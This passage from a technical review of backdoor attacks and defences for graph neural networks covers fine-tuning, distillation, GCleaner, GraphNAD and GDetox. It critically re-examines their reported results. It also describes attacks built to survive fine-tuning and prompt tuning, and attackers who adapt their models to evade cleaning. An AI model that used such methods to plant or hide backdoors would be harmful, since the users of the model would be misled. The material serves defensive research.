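Screening could mislead the user if a supplier publishes clean data with a backdoored model. The detector trains its own model on the clean data and correctly finds no backdoor, but the supplier's model still has one. The user can't easily check that the supplier's weights came from the published data, because training involves random choices and two runs on the same data usually produce different weights.

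A GNN can perform well and still contain a backdoor. Xi and colleagues point out that the attacker can retune the classifier released with the GNN until its accuracy matches the advertised figure. When they attacked a publicly available GNN pre-trained on molecules, accuracy on the user's task fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

### Options for a suspect model

| Option | What the defender needs | Cost | Main risk |
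|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | A replacement, or a way to do without the model | Loss of the model and of anything built on it | The replacement may be no more trustworthy |
| Retrain from scratch | Trusted or well-screened training data | Small for a simple classifier, very large for a foundation model | Residual poison can implant the backdoor again |
| Fine-tune it | The weights and some clean labelled graphs | Low | The backdoor often survives |
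| Clean it with a method such as GCleaner or GraphNAD | The weights and usually a clean set | Moderate, with some loss of accuracy | The defender normally lacks the trigger needed to confirm success |

Only discarding the model is certain to end the risk from its weights, and it requires neither clean data nor knowledge of the trigger. Fine-tuning and cleaning both keep weights from a supplier the defender has reason to distrust, and that supplier may have planted more than one backdoor.

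Users can also sometimes replace a model pre-trained on a large dataset with one pre-trained on far less data, without losing accuracy. The public GNN that Xi and colleagues attacked was pre-trained on 456,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database, which few users could repeat. Its clean version reached 90.4% accuracy on the AIDS dataset, while a GNN pre-trained on the 10,315 molecules of another dataset, Toxicant, reached 93.9%. On Toxicant, pre-training on the 2,000 AIDS molecules gave 95.4%, compared with 94.1% for ChEMBL.

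The case for discarding a suspect model is weaker when the user has very little labelled data, or when every available replacement comes from an unknown supplier. A false alarm would mean discarding a sound model. The defender also has to trace every model fine-tuned from the discarded one, since each may have inherited the backdoor. But for a small classifier whose training data is available, screening the data and retraining is usually practical, and there is little reason to keep the old weights.

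### How far fine-tuning lowers the attack success rate

Fine-tuning is an appealing way to remove a backdoor because many users already fine-tune their models. In the GraphNAD paper, Zhang and colleagues tested it on the protein dataset PROTEINS after a GTA attack, using three architectures that differ in how they combine the features of a node's neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) uses fixed weights, a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the features.

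They also tested plain distillation, in which the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model as the teacher, then trains the original to match the teacher's internal activity on clean graphs. Before either treatment, the average ASR was 93.88% and the average accuracy was 74.42%. The table shows the ASR after each.

| Clean data | GCN, fine-tuned | GAT, fine-tuned | GIN, fine-tuned | GCN, distilled | GAT, distilled | GIN, distilled |
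|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.37% | 85.98% | 42.45% | 72.47% | 79.46% | 41.08% |
| 10% | 79.72% | 63.34% | 35.82% | 69.58% | 52.02% | 30.87% |
| 15% | 72.09% | 58.38% | 27.34% | 47.70% | 31.58% | 23.44% |
| 20% | 63.42% | 38.93% | 22.86% | 59.21% | 23.49% | 20.95% |

Only GIN matches the figures in the paper's abstract, which states that bringing the attack success rate (ASR) below 25% takes 20% clean data with fine-tuning and 15% with distillation. After fine-tuning with 20% clean data, the ASR was still 63% for GCN and 39% for GAT. With distillation, GCN's ASR never fell below 25%, and it rose from 48% to 59% when the clean data increased from 15% to 20%. This reversal suggests that the results vary considerably between runs.

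GIN's lower ASR came with a loss of accuracy. After fine-tuning on 5% clean data, its accuracy was 59.65%, about what a model would score by giving every protein the larger class's label. With 20% clean data, its accuracy rose to 69.88%. GCN reached 74.48% with the same amount, so a defender checking only clean accuracy would have preferred the model in which the backdoor worked best.

Collecting this much clean data is a burden. For PROTEINS, 20% is about 223 graphs, as many as the paper's whole test set. In the main experiments, the defender's clean graphs came from the test set. If the same was true here, the accuracy figures at 20% would be measured on graphs already used for fine-tuning and could be too high.

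Xi and colleagues gave the user even more data, fine-tuning both the public GNN and a new classifier on 40% of the AIDS dataset, about 800 molecules. The ASR was still 99% when the attacker had prepared the backdoor using only 1% of the dataset. Changing the type of classifier did not help much either, as the ASR stayed between 90% and 99.5% with three alternatives on Toxicant.

### Why clean graphs give so little signal

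Fine-tuning changes each weight according to how it affects the error on the clean graphs. In the simplified model, clean graphs have no effect on the trigger's weight, so $w$ stays at 6 however many of them the defender uses. Weight decay would shrink $w$, but only by 0.05% over a thousand steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018), an early paper on backdoor defence, gives the same explanation for real networks. Neurons that respond to the trigger stay almost inactive on clean data, so their gradients are close to zero and fine-tuning barely changes them. Overlap between triggers and clean graphs in real GNNs may explain why the ASR in the PROTEINS test fell gradually instead of staying at 94%.

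Plain distillation has the same weakness. The teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model, and the two behave almost identically on clean graphs. Matching the teacher therefore provides little training signal to change the student, and the teacher may still have the backdoor.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, describe what fine-tuning leaves out. An ideal defence would minimise

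$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the error on triggered inputs when the attacker's label counts as correct. A low value means the backdoor works. A defender without the trigger cannot compute this term, so ordinary fine-tuning minimises only $L_{\text{clean}}$.

They tested the consequences on image models with four attacks, using all the available clean data so that a shortage could not explain the result. Fine-tuning lowered the clean loss, but the backdoor loss also stayed low for three of the four attacks. They then moved the weights further in the same direction, up to twice the distance fine-tuning had covered. This substantially reduced the attack success rate (ASR) and had little effect on the clean loss.

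Their explanation is that poisoned training has already minimised the backdoor loss, so small changes to the weights barely raise it. Near the starting weights $\theta_0$,

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_0 + t\,d) - L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_0) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

where $d$ is the change made by fine-tuning, $t$ is how far the weights move along it, and $H$ measures the curvature of the loss. Doubling the distance quadruples the increase. But the curvature can be zero in some directions, and moving further in those does nothing, as with a change to $s(G)$ that leaves $w$ alone. Distance from the original weights therefore helps only if the change affects the trigger. GIN's large loss of accuracy would fit the idea that its weights moved further than GCN's, although the GraphNAD paper does not report the distances.

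*PBP* (2024), a defence for malware classifiers, perturbs a model's weights before fine-tuning, and reports that training the perturbed model on clean data alone often restored the backdoored behaviour. Some attacks on pre-trained models keep the backdoor dormant until the user fine-tunes, as *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) does with image encoders. A test before fine-tuning could therefore miss the backdoor, which fine-tuning would then activate.

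### Graph foundation models

Luo and colleagues tested GFM-BA, their November 2025 attack designed to survive fine-tuning, on three graph foundation models (GCOPE, MDGPT and SAMGPT). The datasets were three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) and two networks of Amazon products that people buy together (Photo and Computers). They pre-trained each model on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, with five labelled nodes per class.

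The encoder is the part of the model that turns nodes into vectors. Without fine-tuning it, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93% to 100% when any fixed wrong class counted as a success, and 79% to 100% when the attacker had to force a chosen class. CrossBA, an earlier attack introduced by Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2024) in *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, did much worse at forcing a chosen class. Its ASR was about 14% on Cora because its attacker cannot control which of the seven classes the trigger produces.

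Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders of two models on three datasets. The table shows the ASR before and after fine-tuning, counting any fixed class.

| Model and dataset | GFM-BA before | GFM-BA after | CrossBA before | CrossBA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMGPT, Cora | 100.00% | 98.66% | 95.24% | 90.50% |
| SAMGPT, Photo | 100.00% | 96.00% | 96.80% | 87.40% |
| SAMGPT, Computers | 100.00% | 98.60% | 92.00% | 91.40% |
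| MDGPT, Cora | 100.00% | 99.32% | 95.14% | 93.78% |
| MDGPT, Photo | 98.40% | 97.80% | 82.60% | 78.00% |
| MDGPT, Computers | 99.20% | 98.40% | 82.00% | 79.60% |

GFM-BA lost at most 4 points. But CrossBA, which has no special protection against fine-tuning, usually lost little more, so much of the persistence may be due to the mild fine-tuning, which used five labelled nodes per class, or only 35 nodes on Cora. These results apply to a user who adapts a foundation model with very little data, and fine-tuning on hundreds of nodes could have a larger effect.

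GFM-BA differs from a usual backdoor in that it never changes the encoder's weights. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a compromised encoder, but their method trains a separate generator to produce triggers that exploit responses the clean encoder already has. A user who replaced the model with an untouched copy would be just as exposed, and a cleaning method would find no planted link to remove. CrossBA does alter the encoder during pre-training, so its results are better evidence that a planted backdoor can survive this kind of fine-tuning.

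### Prompt tuning with a frozen encoder

Many users of graph foundation models never fine-tune the encoder at all. In prompt tuning, they keep its weights frozen and train a small add-on called a prompt. In the version that Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, the prompt is a vector $p$ added to every node's features, so the encoder computes

$$g_{\theta}(E, X + p)$$

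from the edges $E$ and features $X$. Training changes $p$ but not $\theta$. If the encoder contains a backdoor, every weight that supports it is the same after prompt tuning as before, and the user doesn't get even the partial benefit of fine-tuning.

A prompt could still block a trigger by changing the encoder's inputs, but CrossBA's results suggest this rarely happens. Lyu and colleagues tested the attack with three prompt methods. The attacker controlled pre-training and knew nothing about the later task, which could involve different classes, another dataset or another domain. The attack success rate was at least 87% in every setting, and it was 99% or 100% when encoders were pre-trained on Photo and prompts were trained for citation networks.

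Lyu and colleagues argue that prompts help the backdoor carry over to the new task. A good prompt makes the user's graphs resemble the pre-training graphs inside the encoder, which is why the encoder works on the new task. Their theorem shows that the same resemblance lowers an upper bound on the backdoor's error on that task. Lowering this bound does not prove that the error itself falls, so the measured attack success rates are stronger evidence than the theorem.

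The only defence tested removes edges between dissimilar nodes, and the attack success rate stayed above 70%. Two others were excluded because they involve training the encoder, which prompt tuning is meant to avoid. A user who wants to remove an inherited backdoor would have to unfreeze the encoder, but someone who can reach it only through an online service cannot change its weights.

The backdoor can also be in the prompt. Xue and colleagues consider users who download an encoder from a trusted publisher and a ready-made prompt from an open platform, where an attacker can publish a malicious one. In *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (2024), the attacker supplies both the prompt and its classifier. The user can then easily discard both, keep the trusted encoder, and train a new prompt and classifier on a few trusted examples.

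## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

Fine-tuning on clean graphs often leaves a backdoor in place because those graphs barely activate it, so a cleaning method needs a stronger signal. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues introduced GCleaner, which generates its own trigger and trains the model to ignore it. In January 2025, an overlapping team (also Zhang and colleagues) introduced GraphNAD, which aligns the model's internal activity with that of a fine-tuned copy, without using a trigger.

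Both methods need full access to the weights and a small clean set, but the defender doesn't have to know the trigger or the target label. In the main tests, the clean set is 3% of each dataset, which is 60 molecules for the AIDS dataset. The tests cover only graph classification, and both papers leave node classification to future work.

### How GCleaner finds a substitute trigger

Adding the trigger makes a backdoored model's internal vectors for different graphs much more alike. GCleaner searches for a small subgraph that has the same effect:

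1. Run GNNExplainer on each clean graph and pick the $n$ least important nodes.
2. Pass those nodes' features to a generator, a small neural network that outputs features for $n$ new nodes and the edges among them.
3. Replace the chosen nodes with the generated ones.
4. Run the altered graphs through the backdoored model and compare its outputs for each pair of graphs.
5. Adjust the generator so that the outputs become more alike, leaving the model unchanged. Repeat for 20 passes through the clean set.

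Replacing only unimportant nodes keeps most of the evidence for each graph's real class. The generated nodes can then make graphs from different classes look alike only if the model weights these nodes more heavily than that evidence.

Let $c_{pq}$ be the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for graphs $p$ and $q$, both carrying the substitute trigger. The evident intent is to minimise

$$L_{\text{search}} = \sum_{p,q} \max(0,\; T - c_{pq})$$

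where $T$ is the similarity the search aims for. A pair adds to the loss until its similarity reaches $T$.

Minimising the loss as printed in the paper would make the graphs less alike. Equation 7 defines a loss of $-c_{pq}$ for each pair, and Equation 8 subtracts that loss from $T$, which gives $\max(0, T + c_{pq})$. If $T$ were 0.9, a pair with a similarity of 0.4 would have a loss of 1.3, and a pair with a similarity of 0.9 would have a loss of 1.8. It is clear from the text that similarity should be high, and the paper's formula for an adaptive attack uses Equation 7 with the right sign, so the error is probably in Equation 8. Anyone implementing GCleaner from the formulas would need to correct it.

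### How GCleaner makes the model ignore the trigger

GCleaner next fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the clean set and freezes it as the teacher. The original backdoored model is the student, and only its weights change from here on. Let $G$ be a clean graph and $G'$ the same graph with the substitute trigger. Let $f_s$ and $f_t$ be the logits of the student and the teacher, which are the class scores before conversion to probabilities. The loss has three terms:

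$$L_{\text{forget}} = \lVert f_s(G') - f_s(G) \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert f_s(G) - f_t(G) \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{explain}} = \sum_l \lVert h_l(G') - h_l(G) \rVert$$

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{keep}} + \lambda L_{\text{explain}}$$

The first term penalises any change that the substitute trigger makes to the student's output. If the logits are 2 and −1 without the trigger and −3 and 4 with it, the term is $25 + 25 = 50$. The term is zero when the trigger makes no difference, but it is also zero for a useless model that gives every graph the same logits. The second term prevents this by keeping the student's output on clean graphs close to the teacher's.

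The third term compares heat maps, which show how much each node supports the prediction at each layer $l$. GCleaner computes them with Grad-CAM, an explanation method from image recognition. If $F_{k,v}$ is the value of internal feature $k$ at node $v$, $y$ is the class score and $N$ is the number of nodes, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_v \frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{k,v}}, \qquad h(v) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k F_{k,v}\Big)$$

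A node gets a high value if its active features raise the class score. GCleaner replaces nodes instead of adding them, so $G$ and $G'$ have the same number of nodes and their maps line up. Message passing spreads the trigger's influence to nearby clean nodes, and this term penalises that spread inside the network as well as its effect on the final output.

Zhang and colleagues run this stage for 30 passes, though about 10 are usually enough. They report $\lambda$ as 0.5 in the main settings but as 1 in the ablations, which remove or vary one component at a time.

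### GCleaner's results

The table shows the ASR with the original trigger before and after cleaning. COLLAB contains researchers' collaboration networks, which the model sorts by field of physics, and Fingerprint contains fingerprint images converted to graphs.

| Dataset | Sub-BA | GTA | Exp-BA | Motif-BA | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 79.0% → 0.0% | 91.2% → 3.4% | 84.7% → 0.4% | 86.1% → 0.7% | 1.5 points |
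| COLLAB | 77.5% → 2.5% | 83.1% → 2.0% | 79.4% → 3.3% | 81.5% → 4.9% | 1.9 points |
| AIDS | 95.8% → 6.6% | 99.0% → 2.0% | 96.8% → 6.8% | 95.9% → 4.1% | 2.7 points |
| Fingerprint | 94.3% → 6.9% | 100.0% → 6.9% | 97.9% → 3.1% | 99.0% → 5.2% | 2.0 points |

The Bitcoin results are weak evidence for GCleaner. One class has 845 of the 1,174 graphs and the target label is the other class, so a model that always chose the larger class would have an accuracy of about 72% and an ASR of 0%. The cleaned models had accuracies of 67% to 68%. The backdoored models were hardly more accurate, so the low accuracy is due to the test rather than GCleaner. The COLLAB and Fingerprint results are more convincing because the largest class makes up only 52% of COLLAB and 32% of Fingerprint.

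Zhang and colleagues also added the loss terms one at a time, using Sub-BA on AIDS:

| Terms in the loss | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the backdoored model) | 95.84% | 97.14% |
| Forget | 9.74% | 79.12% |
| Forget and keep | 13.01% | 92.41% |
| Forget, keep and explain | 6.64% | 95.37% |

The first term accounts for nearly all the removal but ruins the model, since always choosing the larger class would give 80% accuracy on AIDS. The second term recovers 13 points of accuracy but slightly raises the ASR. The heat maps then raise accuracy further and lower the ASR.

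The results depend on the type of heat map. Replacing Grad-CAM with GNNExplainer masks gave an ASR of 16.95%, worse than using no heat maps. Against Motif-BA, integrated gradients left a lower ASR than Grad-CAM (2.13% versus 4.08%), but Grad-CAM gave the highest accuracy against all four attacks.

GCleaner also works better against strong backdoors. Zhang and colleagues found that higher poisoning rates and larger triggers made the substitute trigger easier to recover. A weak backdoor, such as one that might result if detection missed a few poisoned graphs, could therefore be harder to find and remove.

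### Why the substitute need not match the original

GCleaner doesn't try to reproduce the attacker's subgraph. It only needs a pattern that activates the same response inside the model. Suppose the model converts a trigger into an internal signal $u(G)$, and the score for the target label is

$$z(G) = s(G) + w\,u(G)$$

The original trigger gives $u = 1$ and the substitute gives $u = 0.8$. With $w = 6$, the substitute raises the score by $6 \times 0.8 = 4.8$. Training can remove this effect by reducing $w$ to zero, which also disables the original trigger, even if the two subgraphs share no nodes or edges.

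But training could also change the earlier layers so that the substitute no longer produces the signal. The weight $w$ would stay at 6, and the original trigger would still work. The forget term would be zero in both cases, so the defender could not use the loss to tell which had happened.

Zhang and colleagues compared placing the substitute on unimportant nodes with placing it on random ones, and their results show how hard success is to predict. Each cell of the table gives the figure for unimportant nodes first, then the figure for random nodes. Similarity refers to how alike the model's internal vectors are for graphs with the original trigger and graphs with the substitute.

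| Attack | Similarity to the original | Substitute's own success rate | Original trigger's ASR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-BA | 0.63 / 0.69 | 98% / 96% | 6.6% / 15.3% |
| GTA | 0.62 / 0.81 | 100% / 100% | 2.0% / 17.5% |
| Exp-BA | 0.69 / 0.76 | 98% / 89% | 6.8% / 19.1% |
| Motif-BA | 0.64 / 0.56 | 80% / 82% | 4.1% / 30.8% |

Random placement gave a closer match to the original in three of the four attacks, but cleaning was worse in all four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random placement can find a pattern that causes wrong predictions without representing the backdoor. For instance, overwriting an important node can change a prediction by destroying the evidence for the right class. So even if a substitute works on every graph, a defender cannot conclude that it represents the backdoor.

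Further training with the real trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) concerns alternative triggers in image models, which are patterns other than the original that can activate the same backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested this kind of defence on DiGress, a model that generates graphs by gradually removing noise. The researchers continued training on graphs that carried the trigger but were paired with the model's normal behaviour, and the attack still worked.

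### How GraphNAD aligns the model with a teacher

GraphNAD adapts neural attention distillation (NAD), a defence for image models. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes NAD as transferring attention patterns to the backdoored model from a teacher fine-tuned on clean data. Attention here means how active the network is at each part of the input.

As in plain distillation, the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model. GraphNAD fine-tunes it for 10 passes through the clean set, then trains the original model for 30 passes on the same graphs. At each layer, the attention on node $v$ is

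$$a(v) = \frac{d(v)}{d_{\max}} \sum_k |F_{k,v}|^p$$

where $d(v)$ is the number of edges at the node, $d_{\max}$ is the highest such number in the graph, and $p$ is usually 2. GraphNAD divides the list of values by its length as a vector, so that only the pattern across nodes counts. The attention loss $L_{\text{AD}}$ is the distance between the student's pattern and the teacher's, which GraphNAD adds up over all layers.

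The three atoms in ethanol's carbon-carbon-oxygen chain have 1, 2 and 1 edges. If the student's squared activations add up to 1, 2 and 8 on these atoms, weighting by edges gives 0.5, 2 and 4, and rescaling to unit length gives 0.11, 0.44 and 0.89. If the teacher's squared activations add up to 1, 2 and 1, its pattern is 0.24, 0.94 and 0.24. The distance between the two patterns is 0.83, and training reduces it mainly by moving the student's attention from the oxygen to the middle carbon.

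The second part of GraphNAD compares how activity changes between layers. For layers $i$ and $j$, it computes

$$R^{ij} = \frac{F^i - F^j}{\lVert F^i - F^j \rVert}$$

for both models and measures how far apart the two sets of values are with a sliced Wasserstein distance. This projects the values onto many lines, sorts them along each line and compares the sorted lists. If one projection gives 1, 3 and 5 for the student and 5, 2 and 2 for the teacher, the sorted lists differ by 1, 1 and 0, for a distance of about 0.82. Adding up these distances over all pairs of layers gives the relation loss $L_{\text{RC}}$. The full loss is

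$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta L_{\text{AD}} + \gamma L_{\text{RC}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification error on clean graphs and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1.

GraphNAD trains only on clean graphs, so it is not obvious why this removes a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues argue that raising activations to a power makes the inactive backdoor neurons more prominent. But squaring reduces the contribution of weak activations relative to strong ones. For example, an activation of 0.1 contributes a tenth as much as an activation of 1 before squaring, and a hundredth as much afterwards.

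The teacher may also still have the backdoor. *GDetox* measured this for a later method that uses the same attention formula. In one test on the citation network Cora, the teacher's ASR was 60%, but the student's was 0.4% after cleaning. The student therefore did more than copy its teacher, possibly because aligning every layer moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does. Wei and colleagues found that moving further from the backdoored weights could weaken a backdoor in image models.

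### GraphNAD's results

The table shows the ASR before and after GraphNAD with 3% clean data, and the range of changes in accuracy.

| Dataset | Sub-BA | GTA | Motif-BA | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 96.3% → 1.5% | 95.5% → 1.5% | 42.7% → 1.5% | −3.7 to +2.9 |
| COLLAB | 77.5% → 0.7% | 92.4% → 0.5% | 81.5% → 0.5% | −5.7 to −2.9 |
| AIDS | 80.9% → 0.6% | 100.0% → 0.6% | 77.5% → 0.6% | −0.7 to +0.7 |
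| Fingerprint | 91.7% → 0.8% | 99.1% → 3.5% | 100.0% → 1.0% | −1.8 to −1.3 |

Neither paper compares the two methods directly, but in two tests on COLLAB both methods start from the same figures. Against Sub-BA, GraphNAD left an ASR of 0.7% and an accuracy of 75.1%, while GCleaner left an ASR of 2.5% and an accuracy of 79.1%. Against Motif-BA, GraphNAD left an ASR of 0.5% and an accuracy of 74.0%, while GCleaner left an ASR of 4.9% and an accuracy of 77.8%. In both tests, GraphNAD removed more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about four points more than GCleaner did.

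Zhang and colleagues report averages over five runs, but the GraphNAD accuracies look like single runs. All twelve match whole numbers of correct predictions in test sets of 157, 700, 280 and 234 graphs, which averages would rarely do. Those sizes also suggest that the clean set was larger than reported, because they are what would remain after removing 6% of each dataset from the original test sets, rather than the reported 3%.

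The ablation also appears to use test sets of different sizes. With only the classification loss, the ASR was 38.66% and accuracy was 91.18%. Adding the relation loss gave an ASR of 10.31% and an accuracy of 90.00%, while adding the attention loss instead gave 3.61% and 89.71%. Adding both gave an ASR of 0.62% and an accuracy of 97.50%. The first three accuracies match a test set of 340 AIDS graphs, and the last matches the set of 280. Some of the apparent gain from combining the two losses may therefore come from a larger clean set.

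### Too few or too many recovered nodes

A defender using GCleaner must choose the number of nodes in the substitute trigger without knowing the size of the real one. On AIDS, where Sub-BA's trigger has about three nodes, Zhang and colleagues tried seven sizes. With a single node, the ASR after cleaning was 23.13%, because a substitute that small captured too little of the backdoor. With the largest size, accuracy fell to 80.64%, about what a model would score by always choosing the larger class.

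A defender can use clean data to tell when the substitute is too large, because accuracy falls, but not when it is too small. The single-node substitute had the highest clean accuracy, 97.82%, slightly above that of the backdoored model, so a defender choosing the size by clean accuracy would have picked it, even though it left more of the backdoor than any other size. It would be safer to increase the number of nodes until accuracy starts to fall, then reduce it slightly.

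### Clean data from another source

Both teams report that 1% clean data was enough to bring the ASR below 10% on all four of their datasets. For AIDS, 1% is 20 molecules, and only about four of them would belong to the smaller class. Both teams also tested defenders who had no clean graphs from the original dataset.

The GCleaner paper also reports cleaning AIDS models with graphs from either NCI1, another set of chemical compounds, or COLLAB, a set of physicists' collaboration networks. The attack success rate was 9% to 13%, compared with 2% to 7% using AIDS graphs. Accuracy was 88% to 93%. The collaboration networks worked almost as well as molecules, which suggests the search for a substitute trigger does not need realistic graphs. However, COLLAB has three classes and AIDS has two, and the paper does not explain how the teacher learned from COLLAB's labels.

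GraphNAD's results with outside data were less consistent:

| Clean data for the AIDS model | Attack | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | Sub-BA | 18.04% | 95.59% |
| NCI1 | GTA | 0.52% | 90.88% |
| NCI1 | Motif-BA | 0.52% | 82.06% |
| NCI109 (also chemical compounds) | Sub-BA | 8.24% | 88.82% |
| NCI109 | GTA | 0.00% | 81.76% |
| NCI109 | Motif-BA | 1.04% | 81.18% |

The model with the highest ASR also had the highest accuracy, so a defender choosing by accuracy would again have picked the wrong model. In three of the six cases, the backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy was barely above the 80% achieved by always predicting the larger class.

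GraphNAD's classification loss may explain much of the damage, because it trains the model on the outside dataset's labels, which describe a different property of the molecules. The same position in a feature vector may also stand for different elements in the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues made the dimensions match by adding a column of zeros to NCI1's features.

A defender who has to borrow clean data would have trouble noticing either problem, because they usually have no trusted graphs of the right kind for measuring accuracy on the real task. Labelling even 20 suitable graphs by hand would give a rough check on accuracy, and those graphs could also serve as the clean set.

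### Damage to the target class

Cleaning can make a model worse at recognising genuine members of the target class. The backdoor ties the trigger to that class, so when the model stops responding to the trigger, it may also stop responding to similar features in genuine members. The GCleaner and GraphNAD teams both compared accuracy class by class and found some decline for the target class. They report that GCleaner's heat maps and GraphNAD's relation loss reduced this decline.

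Overall accuracy can hide a large loss on the target class. In COLLAB, the target class has 775 of the 5,000 graphs, or 15.5%. If accuracy on that class fell by 20 points and accuracy on the other classes stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall by only 3.1 points. GraphNAD's largest loss on COLLAB was 5.7 points. If that loss came entirely from the target class, accuracy there would have dropped by about 37 points. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* makes a related distinction between overall clean accuracy and whether a repaired model preserves its normal performance.

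The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so they must compare accuracy on every class before and after cleaning. This takes more clean data than the cleaning itself. A clean set containing 3% of COLLAB would include about 23 graphs from the target class, so a 20-point drop in accuracy on that class would mean four or five more errors. The check is also more reliable on graphs that the cleaning method did not use.

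### Attackers who prepare for cleaning

An attacker who knows about GCleaner can try to stop triggered graphs from looking alike. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to minimise

$$L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, c_{pq}$$

where $c_{pq}$ is again the similarity between triggered graphs and a larger $\alpha$ spreads them further apart. On AIDS, the attacker could not keep both a high ASR and high clean accuracy as $\alpha$ increased. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two aims conflict, because the attack needs triggered graphs to resemble the target class.

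But the conflict is not inevitable. A classifier needs the triggered graphs to be on the same side of its decision boundary, but they can point in very different directions. If the label depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive, the vectors $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ get the same label, although their cosine similarity is −0.8. The test covers one dataset and one way of spreading the graphs out, so a better attack might succeed.

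GCleaner could recover a pattern that fools the model but is not the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning such a pattern cannot completely remove the backdoor. A search that never reaches a high similarity between graphs may be a warning sign. Reaching high similarity would not prove that the model is safe, since random placement also produced substitutes that worked on most graphs.

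For GraphNAD, the attacker adds the attention loss to GTA's training so that the backdoored model's attention resembles a clean model's. The table shows the results of cleaning these models.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 91.25% | 5.00% | 75.79% | 65.79% |
| COLLAB | 95.80% | 0.00% | 78.24% | 66.00% |
| AIDS | 97.94% | 0.52% | 99.12% | 98.24% |
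| Fingerprint | 100.00% | 7.86% | 59.86% | 58.80% |

GraphNAD still removed most of the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, but accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB. Always choosing the larger class in PROTEINS would give about 60% accuracy. The backdoored model beat that baseline by 16 points, and the cleaned model beat it by only 6.

The attack may not have caused all of this loss. The accuracies match test sets that leave out only 3% of each dataset, half as much as in the main results, so the clean set may have been smaller too. Running ordinary GTA with the same clean set would separate the two causes. The attacker targeted only the attention loss, and an attack that also matched the relations between layers might leave a higher ASR.

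### Later methods and the lack of independent tests

GDetox cleans encoders pre-trained without labels, which neither GCleaner nor GraphNAD was designed for. It keeps GraphNAD's attention maps but trains the teacher without labels, because Sui and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on labelled data can pull the trigger closer to the target class. The teacher learns to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same graph, including versions with small changes chosen to make this as difficult as possible. A further loss makes the student's final vectors agree with the teacher's, feature by feature.

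With 5% clean data, GDetox left an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 3.7% in 20 node-classification tests and 2.6% in 16 graph-classification tests. Removing the attention maps raised the ASR by 31 to 67 points on the four node-classification datasets. Replacing the new teacher with a fine-tuned one, as in GraphNAD, raised it by 9 to 17 points. These results support the use of attention maps but suggest that GraphNAD's teacher could be a weak point for pre-trained encoders.

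GDetox also needs enough clean data. The ASR on Cora was 11.65% with 1% clean data, compared with 0.16% with 9%. Sui and colleagues warn that an attacker could design triggers whose attention patterns mimic those of normal graphs. Such triggers would also be a concern for GraphNAD.

*GraphProt* (Yang et al., 2025) defends a trained model by filtering each incoming graph and taking a majority vote over samples of it. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it leaves the backdoor in place. An earlier method, *GraphMU* (2024), repairs poisoned GNNs by fine-tuning them to forget adversarial samples. GCleaner's claim to be the first method of its kind therefore holds only for removing backdoors, not for repairing poisoned GNNs in general.

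No independent team appears to have published a test of GCleaner or GraphNAD. The GraphNAD paper leaves GCleaner out of its comparisons, although the teams overlap. The GDetox paper, which also shares authors with both, compares GDetox with four other defences. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* tests Praetorian against GNNGuard, RIGBD and two simpler defences, all on node classification. Other teams that tested RIGBD did not reproduce its near-zero ASRs, and the results for GCleaner and GraphNAD could also change when another team trains the attacks.

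## Comparing cleaning methods with detectors

A detector produces a list of flagged graphs, which researchers usually score by recall, precision or F1. A cleaning method produces a model, which they usually score by attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, so the two sets of results have no metric in common. Downer and colleagues report F1 scores for the detectors ED and XGBD, but no ASR for a model trained after screening. Zhang and colleagues, in the GCleaner paper, report the ASR after screening, but no recall or F1.

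### Turning a list of flags into a model

The usual way to compare the two is to filter the data and retrain:

1. Train a model on the poisoned data.
2. Run the detector on the training set and delete every graph it flags.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining graphs.
4. Apply the cleaning method to the model from step 1.
5. Measure the ASR and clean accuracy of both models on the same test graphs.

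The retrained model's ASR depends on how well the detector separates poisoned graphs from clean ones, which poisoned graphs remain, how many clean graphs the detector removes by mistake, and whether the trigger works on a model without a backdoor.

The cutoff applied to a detector's scores can matter more than the scores themselves. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* compares two cutoffs for Praetorian on PubMed. The usual rule found 92% of the victim nodes and left an ASR of 1%. Selecting the top 1% of nodes by score found 97% of the victims, but only 19% of the nodes it flagged as victims were victims, and the ASR was 66%. A defender who sees only recall could therefore pick the setting that leaves the backdoor working.

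### GCleaner's comparison with ED and XGBD

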